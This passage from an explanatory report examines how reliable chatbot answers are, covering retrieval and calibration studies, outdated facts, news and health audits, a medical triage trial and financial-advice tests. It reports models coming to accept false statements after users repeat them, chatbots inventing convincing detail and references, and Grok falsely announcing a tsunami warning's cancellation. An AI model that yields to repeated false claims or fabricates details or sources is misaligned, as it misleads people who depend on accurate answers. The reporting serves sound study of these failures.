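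On the 27 sites that both groups assessed, people's verdicts had no clear relation to NewsGuard's. The system caught every unreliable site, but it also rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. This is a small comparison with one model, and NewsGuard's ratings are judgements too. Still, it gives little reason to expect the father could spot a bad source by how professional it looks.

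### Wrong passages and stated confidence

Once a system has chosen its pages, the model has to read them, and some may be wrong or beside the point. Ideally, its stated confidence would fall when the pages contradict each other and stay the same when they add nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. (This group, based mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is separate from the Yale group that studied hedging.)

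In the first test, a search program supplied three Wikipedia passages for each question. The models' expected calibration error, averaged over four sets of questions, was between 0.41 and 0.58, so their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by 40 to 60 percentage points. The error was much smaller on yes/no questions, at 0.17 to 0.27. Every run included retrieved passages, so the test doesn't show whether supplying them made calibration worse.

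A controlled test gives better evidence about the cause. Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The table shows the effect on stated confidence and on AUROC, the measure of discrimination.

| Added to the correct passage | Stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
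|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages supporting a wrong answer | About the same | 9.1% lower | 16.1% lower |
| Two passages on the topic, without the answer | Higher | 4.6% lower | 10.7% lower |
| Two irrelevant passages | Higher | 8.6% lower | 15.7% lower |

The models' confidence hardly changed when two passages contradicted a third, though a careful reader would have become less sure. Irrelevant text even raised their confidence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised people's confidence. A chatbot that has read ten pages about pharmacies may therefore sound more certain about Mill Street than one that has read only the right page.

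Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on about 2,000 examples in which they first judged whether each passage was useful. Calibration error fell by 10.9% on the kind of question used in training and by 8.0% on other kinds. One rule behind the training is that a model should rely on what it learned in pretraining when passages conflict. This is reasonable for trivia, where the model may well have learned the answer, but not for a pharmacy's holiday hours. If a directory and the pharmacy's own notice disagree, the chatbot should prefer the notice, or report the disagreement and suggest ringing the pharmacy.

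Larger models are probably less prone to these errors, but *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* suggests that they still make them. In that paper, Claude Fable 5 was mildly overconfident about buried evidence.

### Repeating a false claim

False information can also come from the user. Researchers at the University of Arizona repeated 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", to seven models, in some cases up to 50 times. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions in the same chat. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it switched back and forth between rejecting and accepting the statement.

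GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, performed worst of the seven models. Under repetition, it affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. The newest of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

The pattern across topics is more likely to have lasted. Kelley says in *Study*, the university's account of the research, that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure subjects. A model's training text contains a great deal about squares but very little about a shop on Mill Street, so it provides less basis for checking a user's claim about the shop. If the father insists that the pharmacy always opens at nine, the chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that it does.

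Four of the models corrected all their false replies when the researchers showed them those replies in a new conversation. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are less confident in an answer when it isn't presented as their own. Starting a new chat is therefore a sensible precaution after a long argument, although it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

A false claim can also lead a model to add convincing detail. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes tests in which users nudged chatbots to discuss references to Hitler that certain films did not contain. The chatbots often worked accurate historical details into the invented scenes, so a reader who checked only those details would have missed the error.

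### An audit of news answers

The errors described so far come from experiments that each tested part of the process. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined the final answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

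According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. In 31% the problem was with sourcing (missing, misleading or incorrect attribution), and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. ASIS International adds that 81% had at least one problem, including minor ones.

The 20% is closer to an error rate than the 45%, because an accurate answer can still count as having a significant problem if it lacks a source. The journalists had a stake in the outcome, since the study was partly about how assistants treat broadcasters' work, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act on it.

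Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem that the EBU and BBC found, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17% for sourcing problems and 35% for significant problems of any kind, compared with 76% for Gemini on the latter. These differences suggest that poor sourcing depends a good deal on how a company builds its product and is not an unavoidable result of retrieval.

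Some of the errors were incorrect claims attributed to a broadcaster that had never made them. For a reader who doesn't open the citation, this is worse than no citation, because the broadcaster's name makes the claim seem more credible.

On the BBC's own measure, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later study. Companies have since replaced the underlying models, so the current figures may be considerably lower. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

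Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and counted 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. For example, most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. The count can't be turned into an error rate without the total number of answers. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. Retrieval helped in those cases because fact-checkers had already published their findings on the claims.

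### When retrieval verifies an answer

Retrieval can provide a real check on an answer. If the pharmacy's notice for this holiday read "closed", a chatbot that fetched it would probably tell the father that the pharmacy was closed. Wan and colleagues report that earlier research found models largely receptive to the text they retrieve. An answer has passed a real test if it depends on the page in this way and the page would have been different if the claim were false. The answer is then about as trustworthy as the page, apart from any errors the model makes in reading and reporting it.

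The same receptiveness is a weakness when the page is wrong. A directory that lists the pharmacy's usual hours without regard to holidays is no better a check on its holiday hours than last year's notice was. A chatbot could report and cite the directory accurately, and the father would have a supported claim that nobody had verified. Retrieval therefore makes the answer's accuracy depend more on the page and less on the model, which is usually an improvement because the father can inspect the page.

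He should often open the link, even when he has little doubt. Suppose again that a wasted journey takes forty minutes, and that opening the link takes one minute and reveals half of all errors. Opening it is worthwhile if the opening hours have more than a 5% chance of being wrong (1 ÷ (0.5 × 40)), whereas the threshold for the ten-minute phone call was 25%. If the link leads to a directory that doesn't mention the holiday, he should doubt the hours more, perhaps enough to make the call worthwhile.

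## Facts that change over time

Last year's notice on the pharmacy's website was correct when the pharmacist posted it, but it is now outdated. Outdated claims can be harder to spot than invented ones because they come from a real source.

People call a question "time-sensitive" either because its answer changes, as holiday opening hours do, or because the person has to decide soon, as the father does because his daughter is in pain. Many questions are time-sensitive in only one of these senses. Someone helping a choking child has to act at once, but the recommended technique rarely changes. India's population changes every day, but few people need the latest figure urgently. A deadline limits how much anyone can check, while a changing fact can make an answer wrong even for someone with plenty of time.

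### Why an outdated answer can look certain

A model's knowledge cutoff is the latest date its training data cover. If developers stopped collecting text in the spring, the model has no information about a notice that a pharmacist posted that August.

A model can also give an outdated answer about a change that happened well before its training cutoff. Suppose 10,000 pages in the training text give a passport office's old address and 200 give its new one. A pretrained model's probabilities roughly match those proportions, so if a question doesn't mention a date, the model might assign the old address a probability of about 98%. If asked again, it would usually repeat the old address.

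A model that gives a passport office's old address does so because its training data mentions that address often, and nearly all of those mentions were true when people wrote them. This differs from getting an obscure birthday wrong, which happens because the data contains too little about it. The more often people stated a fact before it changed, the more confidently a model is likely to give the outdated answer.

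### Looking for outdated facts in activations

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal that a fact has changed since the model's training cutoff. They collected 1,342 facts about who runs a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, with the date of each change. They asked six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters about these facts, naming a year in each question, and sorted the answers into "temporal knowledge states". The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022.

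| State | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) |
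| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) |

Most people would expect a cutoff to produce only the obsolete-current kind of error, where the answer was right when the training text ended. But across the six models, the published counts include 396 of those and 454 stale recalls. So slightly more than half of these outdated answers named someone who had already left by the cutoff, which fits the idea that older text can outweigh newer text. (These small models invented a name far more often than they gave either kind of outdated answer.)

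The models' uncertainty revealed only some of the stale recalls. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. A screen that flagged high-entropy answers missed 55% of the stale recalls on average. The models were more confident in 31% of the stale recalls than in the median correct answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if entropy carried no information about stale recall.

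Elbadry and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. On held-out facts, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95, while methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.57. They conclude that models encode change over time in a direction separate from confidence and correctness, and that methods which use only those two are "structurally blind" to it.

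A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training, but it can contain information about how likely that change was. For example, a model whose training text ended in 2022 risks giving an outdated answer to a question about a football coach in 2026, and the question includes both the year and the job. Elbadry and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the year by using only years after each model's cutoff. But later years in that range still leave more time for a change, so the year may still have helped the probe.

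They also asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions, about facts that changed between the two dates. The earlier model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. They take this as proof that the probe measures what the model knows. However, they trained a separate probe for each model, so each probe could have learned a different year as its dividing line.

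The probe is therefore best understood as detecting facts that have probably changed. It would still be valuable, because a chatbot could use it to decide when to search.

### Models that know about a change but don't apply it

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and cut the number of wards, the smallest units of local government, from 10,035 to 3,321. Every address lost its district, and many are now in a province with a different name. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses the reform to test whether models that have learned about a change apply it when they answer ordinary questions. It takes the correct answers from official tables and uses places that the reform did not change as a comparison.

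Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province an old ward belongs to, and worded each question three ways. One version was plain, one began with "As of" and a recent month and year, and one began with "After the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models met this threshold.

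Of those 20 models, 14 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to the plain question. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time. Adding the date, which doesn't reveal that anything changed, brought six of the 20 to 100% but helped others much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20% with the date and 78% when the question named the reform.

The newest large models did better on the plain question, with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The strict scoring understates how helpful some answers were. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2%, but 70% of its answers gave the old province and then said that the province had changed, which is enough to warn a reader.

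The old province may be a reasonable answer to a question about an old address, especially one that names an abolished district, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards under their new names, with no district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time and Haiku 5.5 49% of the time. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases. The old addresses therefore seem to explain why the two strongest Claude models gave old provinces, but not why the other models did.

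The models also knew the main changes better than the details. Opus 5.5 named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name, but it gave the right new ward only 65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Four other models knew the new province for 68% to 84% of wards, but the new ward name for at most 4%. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly explain that the government had changed the rules for a benefit, then quote last year's rate.

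Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may favor the old map because there is much more old text, and because a model's effective cutoff often falls before the date its developer reports, but they did not examine any model's training text. If they are right, a date in the question probably helps by making the newer text more relevant. They studied only one reform in one language, and scores varied by up to 10 points when they repeated some of the tests.

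### How often an answer changes

Some facts need checking more often than others, so a chatbot needs to know how long its facts are likely to stay true. To measure this, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) built RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions, in *How often do Answers Change?* Each question belongs to one of twelve classes according to how soon its answer is likely to change, ranging from an hour to many years or never.

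Piryani and colleagues call 1,121 of the questions non-stationary because their class depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but does not change between them. The question about Mill Street is non-stationary because a pharmacy can keep the same hours for years and then change them for a single holiday.

Gemma 3 27B, the best of the six open models tested, chose the right class for 52% of the questions when given some examples, and came within one class for 79%. Llama 3.3 supplied the labels, so these scores measure agreement with another model. In a sample of 240 questions, the majority view of three graduate students matched the label 76% of the time, so some of Gemma's answers that differ from the label may be reasonable. The students also had a sentence or two of context that Gemma lacked.

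In a harder test, Gemma received each non-stationary question in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but right in both for only 15% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21% (0.47 × 0.45). So Gemma probably tended to give the same class even when the context changed. A chatbot with this tendency would treat a public holiday like an ordinary Monday.

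RecencyQA doesn't test whether a model searches when it should, and all the models in the study are now old. Current chatbots may be considerably better at this.

### Tests that go out of date

The answer keys that researchers use to test models also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers no longer matched the current ones. For example, a test released in 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so it would mark "India" wrong.

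The 64% figure is probably too high. It comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where even random answers would disagree with the answer key only half the time. The automatic lookups also contained errors, since reviewers judged about 90% of a sample to be accurate. The figures for the other four tests ranged from 24% to 37%, which is more believable but still a serious problem.

When an answer key is out of date, models can lose marks for giving up-to-date answers. Depending on the model and the test, 8% to 24% of answers to questions about changeable facts were currently correct but marked wrong under the key. GPT-4o mini, one of the better-informed models in the study, had some of the highest rates of such answers.

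This has consequences for calibration, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 90 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Two years later, a fifth of the facts have changed, spread evenly over its right and wrong answers. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but only

90 × (1 − 0.2) = 72

of them are still right, and it is now overconfident by 18 percentage points. The original key would not reveal this, because by that key the model still gets 90 right. Now take a newer model that has learned all the changes, states 90% confidence and gets 90 right by today's facts. By the old key it would get about 72, so it would look overconfident although it is perfectly calibrated.

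A calibration result applies to the date of the answer key as well as the kind of question tested. Good calibration on facts that never change, such as chemical symbols, is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on facts that do, such as visa rules. Corrections that researchers fit to a model's confidence using checked answers can also become inaccurate when those answers go out of date.

### A tsunami warning, a wildfire and a visa rule

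In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's east coast set off tsunami warnings around the Pacific. *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, an SFGATE report reprinted in The Star, describes how chatbots answered questions about the warnings. Authorities issued Hawaii's warning at 2.43 pm. That evening xAI's chatbot Grok posted that they had cancelled it at 3.23 pm and that "Hawaii is safe". But the warning stayed in force until after 10.30 pm, when authorities downgraded it to an advisory.

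Outdated knowledge probably didn't cause this error, although it looks that way. No training text could have covered that day's warning, and the claim had not been true earlier in the day either. Grok may have picked up a cancellation notice for another place or an earlier tsunami. Or it may have made up the cancellation, which was plausible because authorities eventually lift every warning. Four minutes after the false claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so it evidently had access to accurate information. The published report doesn't show what Grok retrieved either time.

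Users also complained about the AI summaries in Google Search. Google replied that Search updates quickly and now showed a dedicated tsunami alert. Such an alert is probably the better design, because software can display a warning's official status without having a language model rewrite it.

A clearer example of an outdated answer comes from Cal Fire, California's fire agency, whose chatbot draws its answers from the agency's own websites. According to LAist's *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*, republished from CalMatters, reporters asked the chatbot whether the Ranch Fire was contained. It replied that the fire was 50% contained as of the "latest" update, on 10 June. That update was six days old, and by then the fire was 85% contained. The chatbot also said the agency had no job openings when the state's job site listed two.

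The answer cited an official source and gave its date, but the information was outdated. The system may have used an old copy of the website or picked an old page over a newer one. LAist doesn't report which. The error made the fire seem less controlled than it was. If a fire were spreading, the same delay could make people think they were safer than they were.

The visa case is the hardest to explain. In June 2026 Lenta.ru reported that ChatGPT had told a Russian father his family could stay in North Macedonia for 90 days without visas. Airline staff in Istanbul refused to check the family in, even after he showed them a screenshot of the answer. According to Mail.ru, the family lost 50,000 roubles on the tickets and the money they had prepaid for their bookings.

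Mail.ru reports that since 15 March 2022 Russians have needed either a Schengen visa or an electronic permit arranged in advance. The rule was more than four years old when he asked, so a recent change does not explain the error, but an older one might. The Moscow Times' *Macedonia Grants Russians Visa-Free Entry* (2013) reported that Russians on business or private visits could stay up to 90 days without a visa. If that arrangement lasted for years, many travel pages would have repeated it, and the model could have followed those pages even though it had also learned the new rule, as happened with Vietnam's provinces.

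But the match is imperfect, because the 2013 rules allowed tourists only 30 days. Ninety days is also a common limit for visa-free travel, so a model with no information about North Macedonia might have guessed it. The chatbot could also have found an old page through a search. All the reports are based on the father's video, and *ИИ подведе руски туристи*, a Bulgarian news report, presents ChatGPT's answer as his claim. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without his exact question and a record of whether the chatbot searched.

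### Putting a date in the question

Developers often include today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Phan and Nguyen found that putting the date in the question itself helps more. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province, for wards whose province had merged into one with a different name.

| Where the date appeared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
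|---|---|---|
| "Today is..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for two others |
| "As of..." at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models |

A tool that looks up the date helped little. Five of six models without reasoning never used it when it was available, and when they received its result anyway, 69% to 99% of answers still named only the old province. One explanation Phan and Nguyen consider is that a date in the system prompt establishes only the current date, while a date in the question also indicates which period the question is about.

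Someone asking about a rule could reasonably begin with "As of" and today's date. The word "currently" worked about as well for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Adding a date carries some risk, though. It made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly place some unaffected wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points. The size of the benefit also varied across other studies that Phan and Nguyen summarise. In one, adding a date led the model to name the newer holder of a post in 61% to 81% of the cases where it had favoured an older one, while another found mostly small gains. A date also can't give the model information about a change that happened after its cutoff.

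### Asking the responsible authority

Retrieval can supply the updated fact if it finds the right page. When Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models a passage from after the reform, the models answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly. They did worse when they also received an older passage, with 14% to 30% of their answers outdated, compared with 2% to 19% with the new passage alone. Putting a date at the top of each passage recovered at most 4 percentage points.

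The five models in this test that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. Most of them were also larger, so their prior knowledge may not be the reason for the low rate. Jiang and colleagues found that old text also led to outdated answers in BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the old answer key. When the model was given the passages, its answers matched the old key 12 percentage points more often than they matched current facts.

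These results suggest that a system should filter out superseded pages before the model reads them, because labelling them with dates is not enough for small models. Using an authority's own website should help, since the authority has a reason to replace its old pages and other publishers often don't. But none of these experiments compared official sources with unofficial ones, and Cal Fire's chatbot shows that an official website doesn't guarantee a current answer. The Russian father didn't check an embassy's website, the right source for a visa rule, until he was about to buy replacement tickets to Bosnia and Herzegovina.

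### Dating the answer

A chatbot can also state how old its evidence is, as Cal Fire's did. None of these studies measured whether readers notice such a date or act on it, but a simple model shows when it should matter. Suppose a page was correct when someone wrote it, and that facts of its kind change at random, once every T days on average. The chance that a page d days old is still correct is at least

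e^(−d/T)

If a fire's containment figure changes once a day on average, a six-day-old figure has about a 0.2% chance of still being correct. If a visa rule changes once in ten years on average, the chance is about 95% for a page from six months ago and about 27% for one from 13 years ago. The reader therefore needs both the date and some idea of how often the fact changes. In RecencyQA, models estimate that frequency, and an error of one frequency class can matter a good deal. A 60-day-old page has a 14% chance of still being correct if the fact changes monthly and a 51% chance if it changes every three months.

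The date in an answer should also be the date of the evidence. Grok's claim about Hawaii included an exact time, 3.23 pm, which made it look as if someone had checked it. If a chatbot reads last year's notice and tells someone that a pharmacy is open "as of today", it hides the notice's age, which would have made them ring first.

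## Whether advice improves decisions

The father can get an answer that is current, well sourced and suitably hedged, and still decide no better than he would have without it. Usefulness is the difference between two outcomes:

effect of the advice = average result with the chatbot − average result without it

A person either asks the chatbot or doesn't, so researchers can't observe the same person's decision both with and without its advice. They instead run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot. If the groups are large, they should differ in little else, so a difference in their average results is probably due to the chatbot. The result also depends on what the other group uses instead, since people without a chatbot still have search engines, relatives and their own knowledge.

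### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, report a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache, and agreed on the best of five options for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

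The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or what they already knew. Everyone chose a course of action and listed the conditions behind it. Each group gave 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

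| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right action 56.3% of the time. But in every group of participants who used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action.

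The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who had a model, and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of the three model groups combined, which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The paper's summary describes the model groups as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

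The result for actions matters more to a patient, because someone who goes to hospital with a dangerous headache will see a doctor there whether they suspected meningitis or a bleed. On this measure, the trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't exclude a small one. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so a model could have helped or harmed one person in twenty without the trial detecting it.

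There was also limited room for improvement. Across all groups, participants chose the right action 43% of the time. If they had all described their scenario completely and done what the model advised, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 percentage points on average, and by only about 6 with Llama 3.

The score counts all wrong actions equally, although staying at home with a bleed in the brain is far worse than calling an ambulance for a migraine. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with no significant difference between those with a model and the control group.

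### Three causes in the conversations

On their own, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. They did so about 69% of the time in conversation with participants, who named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. To find out why the rate fell at each step, Bean and colleagues analysed the conditions mentioned in all the conversations and closely read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and scenario.

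One cause was that people left out symptoms, much as the father never mentioned the antibiotic. In 16 of the 30 conversations, the person gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them.

A second cause was misleading or inconsistent replies. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some models began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the person gave more details.

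The third cause was that people couldn't pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This fits the laboratory finding that readers barely distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

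Medical training may not solve the third problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the trial's results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Those rates greatly overestimate how well real people did, perhaps because simulated patients report their symptoms more completely.

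### Newer models and better questions

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, because even the old models almost always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will lead to better results for real users.

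A model that asked better questions could remove much of the first cause. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a randomised study of AMIE, a system built for diagnostic conversations. The study compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians across 159 scenarios, and AMIE performed strongly on both diagnosis and conversation. This is good evidence that a model can ask useful follow-up questions. Because the patients were trained actors who typed their messages, it is weaker evidence that worried people at home would answer those questions well or act on the result.

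The same paper discusses a study that compared replies to 195 publicly posted health questions. Professional evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies and rated them higher for quality and empathy. Nobody in that study followed the advice, so it measured how good the replies seemed to experts, not how useful they were. The Oxford trial is strong evidence about ordinary people using 2024 models, but rather weak evidence about people using late-2026 models.

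### An audit of health answers

An audit is quicker than a trial because experts rate the chatbot's answers and no patients take part. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions for an audit that *BMJ Open* published in April 2026. Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*. About 30% of all answers were "somewhat" problematic and nearly 20% were "highly" problematic, according to ScienceAlert.

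The finding that half of chatbots' health answers were bad overstates how often they go wrong when someone asks an ordinary question. The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also worded prompts to push the models towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Such a stress test is a good way to find out how answers go wrong.

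Some of the models were old even then. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists versions including ChatGPT 3.5 from November 2022 and Grok 2 from August 2024. Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers problematic, followed by ChatGPT with 52% and Meta AI with 50%. Each model answered 50 questions, so the percentages represent 29, 26 and 25 answers, and another set of questions could easily change the ranking.

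One fault the experts marked was hedging that created a "false balance" between scientific and unscientific views. For example, saying that opinions differ on whether a discredited cancer treatment works would suggest more doubt than the evidence supports. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions.

Studies of later models have found fewer errors, though on different questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports on 44 chatbot answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the 44 met the study's criterion for potential harm. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, but each gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot that is wrong one time in five would still have about a 9% chance of answering 11 questions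 without an error.

References remained a weakness. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found rates of invented references from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The paper also cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, which tested four chatbots on questions from patients seeking advice. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers were problematic, and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

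None of these audits measured what people would have found without a chatbot. A chatbot that gives poor answers to half of the questions about stem cells is still an improvement if three quarters of the pages people would otherwise read are worse, but probably not if they would otherwise have asked a doctor.

### Two ways to judge financial advice

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) applies a similar method to money. Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, had 18 models answer 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. On average, the models made mistakes 57% of the time. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* reports that an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares the research and reports behind an adviser's recommendations) ran the test in July 2026 and asked each model every question five times.

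The marking was strict. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, deadline and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Suppose an answer needs six such points and a model includes each of them 87% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass only

0.87⁶ ≈ 43%

of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in the study. A model can therefore fail more than half the questions while getting most of the individual points right.

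In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) breaks down the failures. The table also converts each share into a percentage of all answers, assuming that 57% of answers failed.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
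| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |

More than half of the failures were omissions, while invented and outdated rules together affected about one answer in twenty. For example, one free model advised a person to pay off the debts with the highest interest first, but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have far more serious consequences in the UK than a credit card balance. The advice about interest was sensible in itself, so someone who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

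The models passed only 12% of the time on harder questions, which involved several interacting tax rules and exact figures, and only 54% of the time on easy questions that needed no calculation. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 61% overall and 33% on hard questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, passing 18% overall. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Randall reports this as a concern about fairness, since people who can't afford an adviser are the most likely to use a free chatbot. Saturn decided what counted as a pass, and it benefits if people conclude that financial advice needs professionals with specialised software, which is a reason to treat the 57% failure rate as a measure of how far the answers were from an adviser's ideal answer.

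KERA News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes a study from the MIT Sloan School of Management in which Taha Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 adults write prompts asking a model for financial advice. The researchers then simulated each person's financial life with and without that advice. On the whole, people who followed it would have ended up with more savings, because the advice was to save more, invest more in shares and take less risk as they grew older.

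The advice was weaker in less routine situations. After a job loss, the model recommended spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh, and it did not suggest using emergency savings. It suggested riskier choices to men than to women. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* adds that the model let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them and recommended spending savings too slowly in retirement.

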